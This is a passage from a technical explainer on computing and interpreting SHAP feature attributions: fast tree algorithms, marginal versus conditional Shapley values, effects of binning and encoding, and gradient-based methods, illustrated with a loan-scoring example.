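where m is the number of background rows. With the same 100 trees, the standard job takes 3.84 billion steps, about 17 times as many as TreeSHAP. The number becomes unmanageable when both datasets have millions of rows.

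Nadel and Wettenstein report that the SHAP library uses at most the first 100 background rows for trees and ignores the rest without warning. An analyst who supplies a sorted table could therefore get a very unrepresentative background. Even a random sample of 100 rows adds noise, which an exact tree algorithm does not reduce.

Newer algorithms avoid the multiplication by grouping background rows that pass the same splits on the path to a leaf, since nothing else about a row matters at that leaf. In the loan example, the 100 background applicants fell into four groups, and five million would fall into the same four. An algorithm can count the rows in each group once and reuse the counts for every explained row. Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci used this idea in 2023 in PLTreeSHAP, whose running time depends on the sum of n and m instead of their product.

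WOODELF, the algorithm that Nadel and Wettenstein propose, takes time in proportion to

m × T × L + n × T × L × D + T × L × 3ᴰ × D.

The first term covers grouping the background rows, the second covers looking up the attributions of the explained rows, and the third covers preparing the lookup tables. The third term contains 3ᴰ because a leaf stays reachable for a pair of rows in three cases at each split: both rows go toward the leaf, only the explained row does, or only the background row does.

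Nadel and Wettenstein tested WOODELF on an XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth 6, trained on network-intrusion data with 127 features. They explained about 3 million rows against a background of 4.9 million.

| Algorithm | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP library | CPU | 8 years (estimate) |
| GPUTreeSHAP | GPU | 3 months (estimate) |
| PLTreeSHAP | CPU | 44 minutes |
| WOODELF | CPU | 162 seconds |
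| WOODELF | GPU | 16 seconds |

The tests ran on Google Colab, a cloud service, with 50 GB of memory for the CPU runs and an Nvidia A100 for the GPU runs. WOODELF was 16 times faster than PLTreeSHAP on the same kind of CPU. The published 165-fold speedup compares WOODELF on a GPU with PLTreeSHAP on a CPU, so much of it comes from the hardware.

On this dataset, WOODELF took 96 seconds on the CPU to compute path-dependent SHAP values, and background values took less than twice as long. For trees of this depth, speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to choose path-dependent SHAP, and an analyst with correlated columns has little reason to accept attributions that depend on the split order. WOODELF may lose its speed advantage on small datasets, where preparing the lookup tables takes up most of the time, but the older algorithms are fast enough there.

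CatBoost's trees allow another shortcut because they test the same condition at every node of a given level. A tree that splits on income and then on debt therefore always has four leaves, one for each combination of results. In the loan example, the training counts in these leaves would be 40, 10, 10 and 40, which are the group sizes that background SHAP needs. Filom and colleagues use these counts to compute marginal Shapley values with the whole training set as background, without access to the training data itself.

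Deep trees remain difficult because 3ᴰ grows from 729 at depth 6 to 14 million at depth 15. In *WOODELF-HD*, Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) found a pattern in the lookup tables that lets them replace 3ᴰ × D with 2ᴰ × D². They tested it on LightGBM models with 100 trees, explaining 118,108 card transactions against 472,432 background rows on a Colab CPU with 50 GB of memory. At depth 6, the new version took 14 seconds and the original took 12. At depth 12, the new version took 104 seconds instead of 58 minutes. At depth 15, it took just under five minutes, while PLTreeSHAP would have taken an estimated 12.8 hours.

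These depths occur in practice. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker cite a study of 38 datasets in which the best maximum depth for XGBoost was around 13, and LightGBM sets no depth limit by default. At depth 21, the older grouping algorithms ran out of memory, while WOODELF-HD took three hours on the CPU and 12 minutes on an Nvidia T4 GPU.

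## Conditional SHAP: Shapley values that take correlation into account

Kernel SHAP and background SHAP may pair an income of 80 with a copied income of 35, because they fill in absent features regardless of the present ones. Conditional SHAP fills in only values that could occur alongside the present ones. It changes the value function but not the Shapley formula.

### The two value functions

Write x_S for the explained row's values of the features in coalition S, and X_R for the values of the remaining features, which vary from row to row. The value functions are

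- marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

where E stands for an average. The marginal version averages over all rows. The conditional version averages only over rows that share the explained row's values for the features in S. Research papers also call marginal values "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold".

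Take the original loan model with its unused income copy, and the applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 10. Debt is independent of the other two columns, so it gets 0.5 under both definitions. With debt absent, the coalition values are:

| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Copy | 0 | 0.6 |
| Income and copy | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two definitions give different values only when the copy is present without income. In that case, the marginal version averages over all applicants' incomes, while the conditional version averages only over applicants whose copied income is 80, and whose income is therefore also 80. The marginal attributions for income, copy and debt are therefore 0.6, 0 and 0.5. Under the conditional definition, whichever income column is added first contributes 0.6 and the other contributes nothing, so the attributions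 are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5.

The other two loan models, which give every real applicant the same score, also get conditional attributions of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. Their marginal attributions for income were 0.3 and 30.6.

The definitions can disagree even when the model uses every column. Suppose we drop the copy, and income and debt have bell-shaped distributions with a correlation of 0.5. Someone who earns 80 then has an expected debt of 27.5 instead of 20, so knowing only the income raises the expected score by 0.225. Someone with a debt of 10 has an expected income of 40, so knowing only the debt raises it by 0.3. Averaging over both orders gives conditional values of 0.51 for income and 0.59 for debt, so debt now ranks first. The marginal values are still 0.6 for income and 0.5 for debt.

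### Objections to impossible rows

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that Kernel SHAP can give very wrong explanations when features are dependent, even for a linear model. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that marginal Shapley values depend on how a model behaves outside its training data.

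Frye and colleagues compared marginal and conditional Shapley values on simulated rows of 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every row correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, and conditional values failed far less often. The simulation is an extreme case, because the features are so closely related that mixing values from two rows usually creates a new outlier.

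In their second experiment, which was closer to an audit, they trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when sex was switched. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of people, but its marginal value for sex was zero. The conditional values of the two networks were similar. An owner could therefore hide a model's dependence on sex from an auditor who relied on marginal values, since the model can use correlated columns in place of sex.

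A nonzero conditional value for sex would appear even if the model used only working hours, provided one sex worked longer hours on average. The value shows that predictions differ between the sexes, but the auditor still has to find out why.

Frye and colleagues also clarified what conditional values measure. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes/no questions about other drugs, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten features. The average accuracy each feature added across those forests agreed with the original forest's conditional values. Conditional values can therefore be relied on to indicate how well each feature predicts the outcome only when the model is accurate.

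### Objections to crediting unused columns

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a causal argument to defend marginal values. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number entered into the model. Even if the real quantities influence each other, changing the entered number doesn't change the applicant's other columns, so marginal values correctly describe its effect on the output. Changing the copy of income wouldn't change the loan score, so the copy should get a value of zero.

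Janzing and colleagues think Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition of SHAP is wrong and their marginal approximation is right. They wanted to stop others from trying to improve the software by estimating conditional averages more accurately.

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which an unused feature gets half the credit. The model returns y² and ignores x, and the data contain three kinds of row:

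| Share of rows | x | y | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| About half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About half | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average prediction is about 2.5, so the attributions for the first row must add up to 22.5. Every row with x = 5 also has y = 5, so knowing x alone gives an expected prediction of 25, as does knowing y alone. Each feature therefore gets 11.25, although changing x would never change the prediction.

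They also show that sparse data can give all features equal shares, whatever the model does. The most direct way to compute a conditional average is to average the predictions for the training rows that match the explained row on every present feature. If the applicant earns exactly 80,137 dollars and owes exactly 10,212, the only match may be the applicant's own row. Every nonempty coalition then has the value of the full prediction, so income and debt in the loan example would get 0.55 each.

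Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same problem in a diabetes model that used only three of its ten features. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. Counting rows as matches if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations helped, but the attributions depended on the tolerance. This is a problem with the estimate, not the definition, because better estimators can use rows that are merely similar. The 11.25, by contrast, would remain even with unlimited data.

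Conditional values also depend on which columns the analyst includes in the explanation. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit, and the importance of the other features fell.

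### A question about the model or about the data

Simulations have not settled which definition is better, because each side measured errors against its own definition. Aas and colleagues treated conditional values as the truth. In a linear model with three features, Kernel SHAP did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models but treated the marginal value, weight × (value − mean), as the truth, and conditional values had larger errors.

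Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit someone who wants to know why a particular model made a decision, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit someone who wants to learn about the world. The researchers tested each with an example.

One experiment used a logistic regression that predicted default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. It ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced the top features with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was close to guaranteed, since a feature's marginal value in a linear model is exactly the change from replacing it with its average. Real applicants also can't change one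 feature so freely, because they can't choose their age and a change in one part of their finances often affects others.

They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal value, because conditional values gave some credit to genes the lasso had ignored.

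However, marginal values did about equally well when Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting and tuning the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a 2018 laptop. So even when the question is about the data, changing the model may be better than changing the explainer.

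Chen and colleagues' distinction is useful but incomplete, since "the model" can mean its formula or its behaviour on real applicants. The lender's third model has a marginal value of 30.6 for income, which is true to the formula but useless to an applicant. An auditor of the retrained census network wants to know about the model, but the marginal value of zero for sex would mislead them about how it treats real people. It makes sense for such an audit to compute both the marginal value, which shows whether the formula uses the column, and the conditional value, which shows whether predictions vary with it.

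*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends, as a rule of thumb, marginal values for sparse models and conditional values for highly correlated inputs. But the lasso in the gene experiment was sparse and conditional values still worked better, so it is safer to choose by the purpose of the explanation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as "a source of controversy".

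### Estimating conditional averages

For marginal values, an analyst can choose 100 background rows once and reuse them. Conditional values need a new set of plausible rows for every combination of coalition and explained row. With Kernel SHAP's default of 2,088 coalitions, the standard job needs about 2.1 million sets. At 100 rows per set, it still takes 208.8 million model evaluations, but the explainer must also learn how the columns depend on each other. Aas and colleagues used up to 1,000 rows per set, which would require 2.1 billion evaluations.

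They propose several ways to obtain these rows:

- **Gaussian:** Assume that all columns are jointly normal. The means and covariances of the training data then give a formula for the distribution of the absent features. With a correlation of 0.5, an applicant who earns 80 would get debts drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 27.5 and a standard deviation of 8.7.
- **Copula:** Convert each column to a bell shape using its ranks, draw values as in the Gaussian method, and convert them back. This allows skewed columns but still assumes a normal pattern of dependence.
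- **Empirical:** Take the absent values from real training rows, and give more weight to rows that resemble the explained row in the present features. The analyst has to choose how quickly the weight falls with distance.
- **Combined:** Use the empirical method for coalitions of up to three features and the Gaussian or copula method for larger ones, where few training rows are similar enough.

Aas and colleagues tested these on boosted trees with ten skewed, correlated features. The average error, measured against the true conditional values, was 1.18 for both Kernel SHAP and path-dependent SHAP. It was 0.53 for the copula method, 0.38 for the Gaussian, 0.31 for the empirical, and 0.20 for the empirical and Gaussian combined. The combined method took as long as Kernel SHAP when its weighting rule was fixed, and tuning that rule was the slowest part.

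Generative methods train a model, often a neural network, to produce plausible values for any set of absent features. They don't assume that the features are normally distributed, and an analyst can reuse the trained generator to explain any predictive model of the same data.

Regression methods run the model on the training rows, without creating artificial ones, then fit a regression that estimates the model's predictions from the present features alone. The regression with the lowest expected squared error is exactly the conditional average. The analyst can fit a separate regression for each coalition or a single surrogate for all of them. Frye and colleagues compared a surrogate with a generative network on four datasets. The surrogate was more accurate on all four and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations, but it has to be retrained for each model.

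In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) recommend Gaussian-style methods when the analyst knows the approximate distribution of the data. Otherwise they suggest a generative method or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. Regressions take longer to train than sampling methods but then explain each row faster, so they suit jobs with many rows to explain.

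### Using TabPFN for the regressions

Fitting a separate regression for every coalition is usually accurate but slow, since 20 features would need over a million regressions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) instead uses TabPFN, a tabular foundation model that needs no fitting. For each coalition, TabPFN receives only the columns in that coalition and predicts the output of the model being explained.

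The first simulation used eight normally distributed features and a nonlinear model with interactions, for which the true Shapley values could be calculated. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method. Methods that assumed normal or nearly normal data were even more accurate, but became notably less so when the data came from a different distribution.

They then used five real datasets. The true values are unknown for these, so they measured error as the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated coalition value. This error is lowest when the estimate equals the conditional average, but it can't reach zero because the absent features also affect the prediction. The table gives the lowest error of each kind, with running times in brackets.

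| Dataset and number of features | Marginal sampling | Best method without TabPFN | TabPFN, separate regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 | 8.679 | 1.169 (2 minutes) | 1.135 (2 minutes) |
| Abalone, 8 | 9.144 | 1.180 (12 hours) | 1.142 (4 minutes) |
| Diabetes, 10 | 0.196 | 0.126 (2 seconds) | 0.125 (12 minutes) |
| Wine, 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 (9 hours) | 0.129 (29 minutes) |
| Adult, 14 | 0.041 | 0.026 (35 days) | 0.029 (3 days) |

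TabPFN had the lowest error on three of the five, but its advantage is smaller than it appears in the headline comparison. On the abalone data with eight features, a conventional regression method reached an error of 1.185 in under four minutes, so 12 hours was not the only alternative to four minutes. On the diabetes data, where the model being explained is linear, plain linear regressions were practically as accurate and took two seconds. TabPFN also ran on a graphics card, while the other methods ran on an ordinary processor.

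Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse where it was not the best method. This is fair for Adult but not for Wine. On Wine, TabPFN's error was 82% higher than that of random-forest regressions and not far below that of marginal sampling. The model being explained on Wine is a random forest, whose predictions change in steps, and TabPFN approximates smooth models better.

By default, TabPFN averages eight passes over the data, which took three days to explain 162 people in Adult. A single pass still took 11 hours, with the same error to three decimals. Olsen and Christensen evaluated all 16,384 coalitions for Adult, and 20 features would have 64 times as many. Sampling 2,088 coalitions would reduce the time for a single pass to about an hour and a half at Adult's rate per coalition, but would add some sampling error.

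Olsen and Christensen also tried a faster method, which failed. They kept the full table as context and marked the absent values as missing in the rows to explain, rather than removing the absent columns from the context. With this method, one version of TabPFN had an error of 5.07 on the seven-feature abalone data. The researchers suspect that its pretraining included too few tables with entire columns missing.

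### Grouping correlated features

Treating correlated columns as a single feature takes far less computation. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the Shapley formula to groups of columns, so all columns in a group join a coalition together. Five groups have only 32 coalitions, however many columns they contain. With marginal values, the standard job would need 3.2 million model evaluations instead of 208.8 million, and it would not have to sample coalitions.

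Grouping can also make the choice of value function irrelevant. With income and its copy in one group, the group gets 0.6 and debt gets 0.5 under both value functions in all three loan models. This requires taking both income values from the same background row, so that they still match. More generally, if the groups are independent, conditional and marginal averages are the same, so there is no need to estimate a conditional distribution.

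Amoukou and colleagues warn that adding up the Shapley values of a group's columns generally gives a different result from computing one value for the whole group. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two are equal if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of functions that each use only one group.

Suppose the lender awards one bonus point for a very high income combined with very low debt, and both are so rare that the expected bonus is close to zero unless both are known. If income and debt are the only features, each gets half a point. If the copy of income is added and the values are conditional, debt completes the combination whenever at least one income column comes before it in the order, which happens in two thirds of the orders. Debt therefore gets 0.67 and each income column gets 0.17. Listing income twice reduces its total credit from 0.5 to 0.33, and grouping the two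 columns restores the equal split.

An analyst can group features by meaning, such as all those about a house's location, or by how strongly they are correlated. Aas and colleagues used correlation to sort 28 features of a mortgage-default model into 12 clusters, then added up the individual Shapley values in each. This did not remove the disagreement between the definitions. For one customer, the cluster that raised the predicted risk most under their combined method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP.

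Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for choosing groups and suggest comparing several groupings. As with grouped permutation, a group's score doesn't show which of its columns matter. A lender who grouped a forbidden column with permitted ones therefore couldn't use the score to check whether the model uses the forbidden column.

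## What happens to SHAP values when a feature is rescaled, binned or re-encoded

Exact Shapley values don't change when an analyst recodes a feature one-to-one and converts the model and the background data to match. Much everyday data preparation doesn't meet these conditions. For example, sorting ages into bands discards information and can change the attributions a great deal.

### Why one-to-one recoding changes nothing

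Suppose a function T recodes each column separately and always gives different values different codes. Write f for the original model and f′ for the rewritten one, which undoes the recoding and then applies f. To value a coalition S, the explainer mixes two rows. It takes the features in S from the row being explained, x, and the rest from a background row, b. Because T works column by column, mixing two recoded rows gives the same result as recoding the mixed row:

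mix(T(x), T(b), S) = T(mix(x, b, S)).

The rewritten model undoes T, so

f′(mix(T(x), T(b), S)) = f(mix(x, b, S)).

Every coalition therefore keeps its value v(S), and because the Shapley formula depends only on these values, every attribution stays the same. This holds for both a single baseline and an average over background rows. It also holds for conditional values, because two applicants have the same recoded income exactly when they have the same income, so the conditional averages use the same applicants as before.

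Amoukou and colleagues prove that conditional Shapley values stay the same under any smooth, reversible transformation of a feature. Sundararajan and Najmi show that baseline and conditional Shapley values both have affine scale invariance, meaning that they don't change when a feature is shifted or its units are changed. This is one of five main conditions that, together, only baseline Shapley values satisfy.

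In dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the loan model becomes 0.00002 × income − 0.00005 × debt. The applicant with an income of 80,000 and a debt of 10,000 gets

- income: 0.00002 × (80,000 − 50,000) = 0.6
- debt: −0.00005 × (10,000 − 20,000) = 0.5,

the same as before. A plain gradient, by contrast, would shrink by a factor of 1,000.

If the analyst forgets to convert the background incomes from thousands, the explainer compares 80,000 with an average of 50, and income gets an attribution of 0.00002 × (80,000 − 50) = 1.6. The attributions still add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average prediction, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the mistake. But that average prediction is now about −1 instead of 0, so comparing it with the model's average prediction on real data can reveal the mistake.

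Recomputing the baseline after a nonlinear recoding is a subtler mistake. Suppose half of the applicants earn 30 and half earn 70, and the lender switches from income to its logarithm. The average of the logarithms corresponds to an income of 45.8, not 50, and using that average as the baseline raises income's attribution from 0.6 to 0.68. Using the logarithm of the old baseline, 50, keeps the attribution at 0.6.

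K-means summaries of the background can also depend on units, because k-means groups rows by distance. If income is in dollars and debt is in thousands of dollars, the groups would depend almost entirely on income. Averaging within each group would hide most of the spread in debt, which matters when the model is nonlinear.

### Bands and merged categories

Suppose the lender keeps the loan model but bins income into two halves, replacing each applicant's income with the average for their half, 34.5 or 65.5. The applicant's income of 80 becomes 65.5, and income's attribution falls from 0.6 to 0.02 × (65.5 − 50) = 0.31. Debt's attribution is still 0.5, so debt now ranks first. Binning can also raise an attribution. For an applicant with an income of 51, income's attribution rises from 0.02 to 0.31.

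Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, uses the same mixing argument to show that banding the inputs to a fixed model gives exactly the same Kernel SHAP values as explaining the original model for the banded row against a banded background. The attributions change because the model receives different inputs, and the Shapley formula divides the credit correctly for those inputs.

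Patel tested how binning age affects SHAP values, using a random forest that predicts from 1994 US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel kept the forest fixed and replaced each age with the midpoint of its band. With three bands of equal width, for example, everyone under about 41 became 29. Patel ran Kernel SHAP on the predictions for the same 120 people each time, and also reran it on the unchanged data to measure its random noise.

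| Age bands | Median change in age's attribution, as a multiple of the noise | People whose predicted class changed | People with a large change in age's attribution but the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 3.3% | 85% |
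| 10, equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.8% | 45% |

A change is "large" if it exceeds 95% of the changes from rerunning the explainer. Checking that the predictions survive a change in data preparation is weak evidence that the explanations do. But the rankings barely moved, and the top three features typically stayed the same. Even with three equal-width bands, the median change was only about 5% of the total attribution. The bands would be noticeable to someone comparing the sizes of attributions, but hardly to someone who only wants a shortlist of important features.

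LIME's age coefficient changed by more than its noise in only two of the six cases, both of which used three bands. Patel does not conclude that LIME is more trustworthy. LIME was noisier to begin with, and its straight-line fit may average out the steps between bands.

Merging categories has a similar effect. Suppose the loan model also adds 0.4 for homeowners, and 50% of applicants own their home, 40% rent and 10% live with their parents. The average bonus is 0.2, so a tenant's SHAP value for housing is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. If the lender merges owners and tenants and enters them all as owners, the average bonus rises to 0.36, and the tenant's SHAP value becomes 0.4 − 0.36 = +0.04. The model still scores owners and tenants differently on the original data, but the explanation no longer shows this.

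### One-hot columns as separate players

One-hot encoding replaces a category column with one yes/no column per category. It loses no information, but it adds players to the Shapley formula, so the proof above does not cover it.

Suppose the lender gives a one-point bonus to homeowners with low debt. Owning a home and having low debt are both rare and independent of each other, and everyone who doesn't own a home rents. If housing is a single feature, housing and debt each get half a point. Now suppose housing is split into two features, "owns" and "rents", and the model checks that "owns" is yes and "rents" is no.

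| How the explainer treats housing | Housing, total | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two columns, marginal values | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Two columns, conditional values | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With marginal values, the bonus needs all three columns, so each gets a third. With conditional values, either housing column determines the other, so the split is the same as when the loan data listed income twice. In both cases, adding the values of the two housing columns gives the wrong total for housing.

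Amoukou and colleagues prove that treating a category's encoded columns as a single player always gives the original feature's conditional SHAP value. In their simulation of a model with one categorical and three numerical features, computing a value for each encoded column and summing them often gave a total with the wrong sign for the category, and also changed the numerical features' attributions. For marginal SHAP values, summing is safe if the category does not interact with other features.

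Jullum and colleagues suggest using their grouping method for one-hot columns and provide it in the R package shapr. Another solution is to put the encoding inside the model. In Patel's experiment, the forest used 106 encoded columns, but the explainer was given only the 12 original ones. Otherwise, occupation alone would have received 15 attributions. Putting the encoding inside the model works with any explainer that needs only predictions, but not with tree algorithms, because they use the model's splits, which refer to the encoded columns.

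### Age bands and racial categories in census data

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets from the 2018 American Community Survey for Virginia. ACS Income has 46,144 rows and eight features, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. ACS Public Coverage has 25,524 rows and 16 features, and the task is to predict whether a person has public health insurance. The researchers one-hot encoded every categorical column and trained XGBoost models.

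Some of their experiments kept the classifier fixed and changed only the data given to the explainer. For one person in ACS Income, age was the most important feature, with an attribution of 0.99. The researchers then grouped ages into 12 equal-width bands and replaced each age with the median of its band. Age's attribution fell to 0.37, making it the fifth most important feature. They explain the effect with a hypothetical applicant aged 30, who is unusually young for a small dataset. When that age is recorded as "under 50", it becomes typical of the dataset, so it accounts for much less of the difference from other applicants.

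Other experiments trained a new model for each set of bands. Age became more important on average as the number of bands grew, but for people whose top feature had been age, it often fell three to five places. The largest shifts were 20 places. ACS Income has only eight features, so the ranking must have counted one-hot columns separately, and far fewer than 20 real features can have overtaken age. Retraining also changes the model, so the explainer's input is not the only possible cause of these shifts.

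Patel's results suggest that retraining can change attributions even when it hardly changes accuracy. A second forest, trained on banded ages, was almost as accurate as the first, but the median change in age's share of the total attribution was about 2%, roughly twice the change with five bands and no retraining.

Hwang and colleagues started with four race categories (White, Black, Asian and Other) and tried six ways of merging them, four that produced two groups and two that produced three. They calculated the total attribution for race by adding up the one-hot columns, which may not be valid given Amoukou and colleagues' result. Merging White and Black people into one category, without changing the classifier, brought the importance of race in ACS Public Coverage close to zero. For about 98% of people, the attributions still added up to the classifier's original decision.

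The classifier still used race. After the merger, most people probably shared a category with most of the rows they were compared with, so race could explain little of the difference between them. Separate experiments used models retrained with all but one racial category combined. The average importance of race fell in every case. When Asian was the category kept separate, race was the top feature for fewer people than with the original categories, but its average attribution among those people was higher.

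Hwang and colleagues warn that a model's owner could exploit such choices to make a protected feature look unimportant.

### Log-odds, probability or decision

Changing the output scale also changes the attributions, even if nobody touches the features. Suppose the loan score is the log-odds of repayment, and the lender approves anyone with a score above 0. Suppose also that income and debt are independent and bell-shaped. The applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 10 then has three different explanations:

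| Output | Gap to explain | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Probability of repayment | 0.25 | 0.135 | 0.115 |
| Approval (1 for yes, 0 for no) | 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

Income ranks first on the first two scales. Debt ranks first on the third because its effect on the score varies more than income's, so knowing it removes more of the uncertainty about the decision. With no information about the applicant, the probability of approval is 0.5. Knowing only the income raises it to 0.885, knowing only the debt raises it to 0.894, and knowing both raises it to 1. Income therefore adds 0.385 if it comes first and 0.106 if it comes second, an average of 0.245. Debt adds 0.394 if it comes first and 0.115 if it comes second, an average of 0.255.

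*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* measures how often such disagreements occur, using a million simulated rows and two features, one with twice the other's influence on the log-odds. When the log-odds varied moderately, the top feature differed between the log-odds and probability explanations for 4% to 6% of rows, and a feature's sign differed for 6% to 11%. Between the log-odds and decision explanations, the top feature differed for 7% to 11% of rows and a feature's sign for 22% to 24%. When the log-odds varied very little, the log-odds and probability explanations almost always agreed.

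The paper recommends explaining whichever output the lender uses, which for a refusal would be the decision. This is sensible, but it makes explanations jump at the cutoff. In the loan example, two almost identical applicants, with scores of 0.01 and −0.01, get attributions that add up to +0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other. Explaining the log-odds instead of the decision avoids this jump.

A feature's effect can look small in probability when the model is nearly certain. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives an example with two cues that support the same prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943.

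Even when an explanation is in log-odds, its values depend on whether log-odds or probabilities are averaged over the absent features. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, consider log-odds that could be 0 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the absent features. The average log-odds is 2, but averaging the two probabilities first gives 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

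According to its documentation, SHAP's tree explainer by default returns values in log-odds for XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers but in probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests. The default values for a random forest therefore can't be compared directly with those for an XGBoost or LightGBM classifier.

### What an explanation report should record

To let someone else interpret and repeat an explanation, a report should give:

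- the columns as the explainer received them, including band edges, the value that stands for each band, merged categories, and any grouping of one-hot columns
- the exact model, and whether anyone retrained it after recoding the data
- the baseline or background rows, their units, and how the analyst chose them
- the output scale, and whether the explainer averaged log-odds or probabilities
- the type of Shapley value, the software version and settings, and the variation between repeated runs.

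Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model. An auditor who receives ages only in bands can't check what the explanation would have been with the original ages.

Reports of SHAP values should describe the background data in as much detail as the features, because the choice of background can change the explanation. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, missed payments were the main reason for one applicant's refusal when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. The main reason became heavy use of available credit when the comparison group was people who had passed despite similar payment histories.

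Repeated runs show whether a difference between two encodings is larger than the explainer's noise. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran Kernel SHAP on a neural network for credit scoring, with a new random background of 100 rows each time. The top feature differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons, although the model and the applicants had not changed. Compared with random backgrounds, k-means backgrounds gave more consistent results, but these were roughly three to eight times as far from the results with the full training data.

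## Gradient methods: saliency, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients

Kernel SHAP has to evaluate the model on many coalitions. Gradient methods instead use the model's slopes, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes. The software that trains neural networks can compute the slopes for all features at once, so these methods need little computation. However, some give different attributions when an analyst changes a column's units or zero point.

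### Three ways to use a slope

Write ∂f/∂xᵢ for the slope of the model f with respect to feature i. The three methods are:

- **Saliency**, or the plain gradient: ∂f/∂xᵢ at the explained row. Some versions report its absolute value.
- **Gradient times input**: xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, also at the explained row.
- **Integrated Gradients**: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, where x′ is a baseline row.

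Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the explained row (α = 1). For each feature, it averages the slope along that line and multiplies the average by the change in that feature.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients because the slope at a single point can miss a feature's effect. Suppose the lender stops giving credit for income above 60. For an applicant who earns 80, a little more income changes nothing, so the slope is zero. Saliency and gradient times input then both give income zero, although income did help this applicant. With a baseline income of 50, the slope is 0.02 over the first third of the line from the baseline to the applicant and zero after that. The average slope is 0.0067, and multiplying it by the change of 30 gives 0.2, which is what the applicant gained by earning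 80 instead of 50.

If the model's output is continuous, the attributions from Integrated Gradients add up to the difference between the two rows' predictions. A computer can measure the slope at only a limited number of points, so the attributions it calculates may be inexact. With 50 equally spaced points, income would get 0.192 in this example instead of 0.2. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total against the difference in predictions and adding points if they don't match.

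### Cost and access to the model

A gradient pass runs the network forwards to get the prediction, then backwards to get the slopes. As a rule of thumb, it takes about as long as three predictions. Saliency and gradient times input need one pass per row, so the standard job takes 1,000 passes.

Integrated Gradients needs one pass for each point on the line. The *Integrated Gradients* documentation for Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch networks, gives a default of 50 points, or 50,000 passes for the standard job. Google Cloud also suggests starting with 50 and allows up to 100. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network.

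If each pass counts as three model evaluations, 50,000 passes equal 150,000 evaluations, about one and a half times as many as permutation importance requires and less than a thousandth of Kernel SHAP's 208.8 million. The number of passes does not depend on the number of columns, and repeated runs give the same result.

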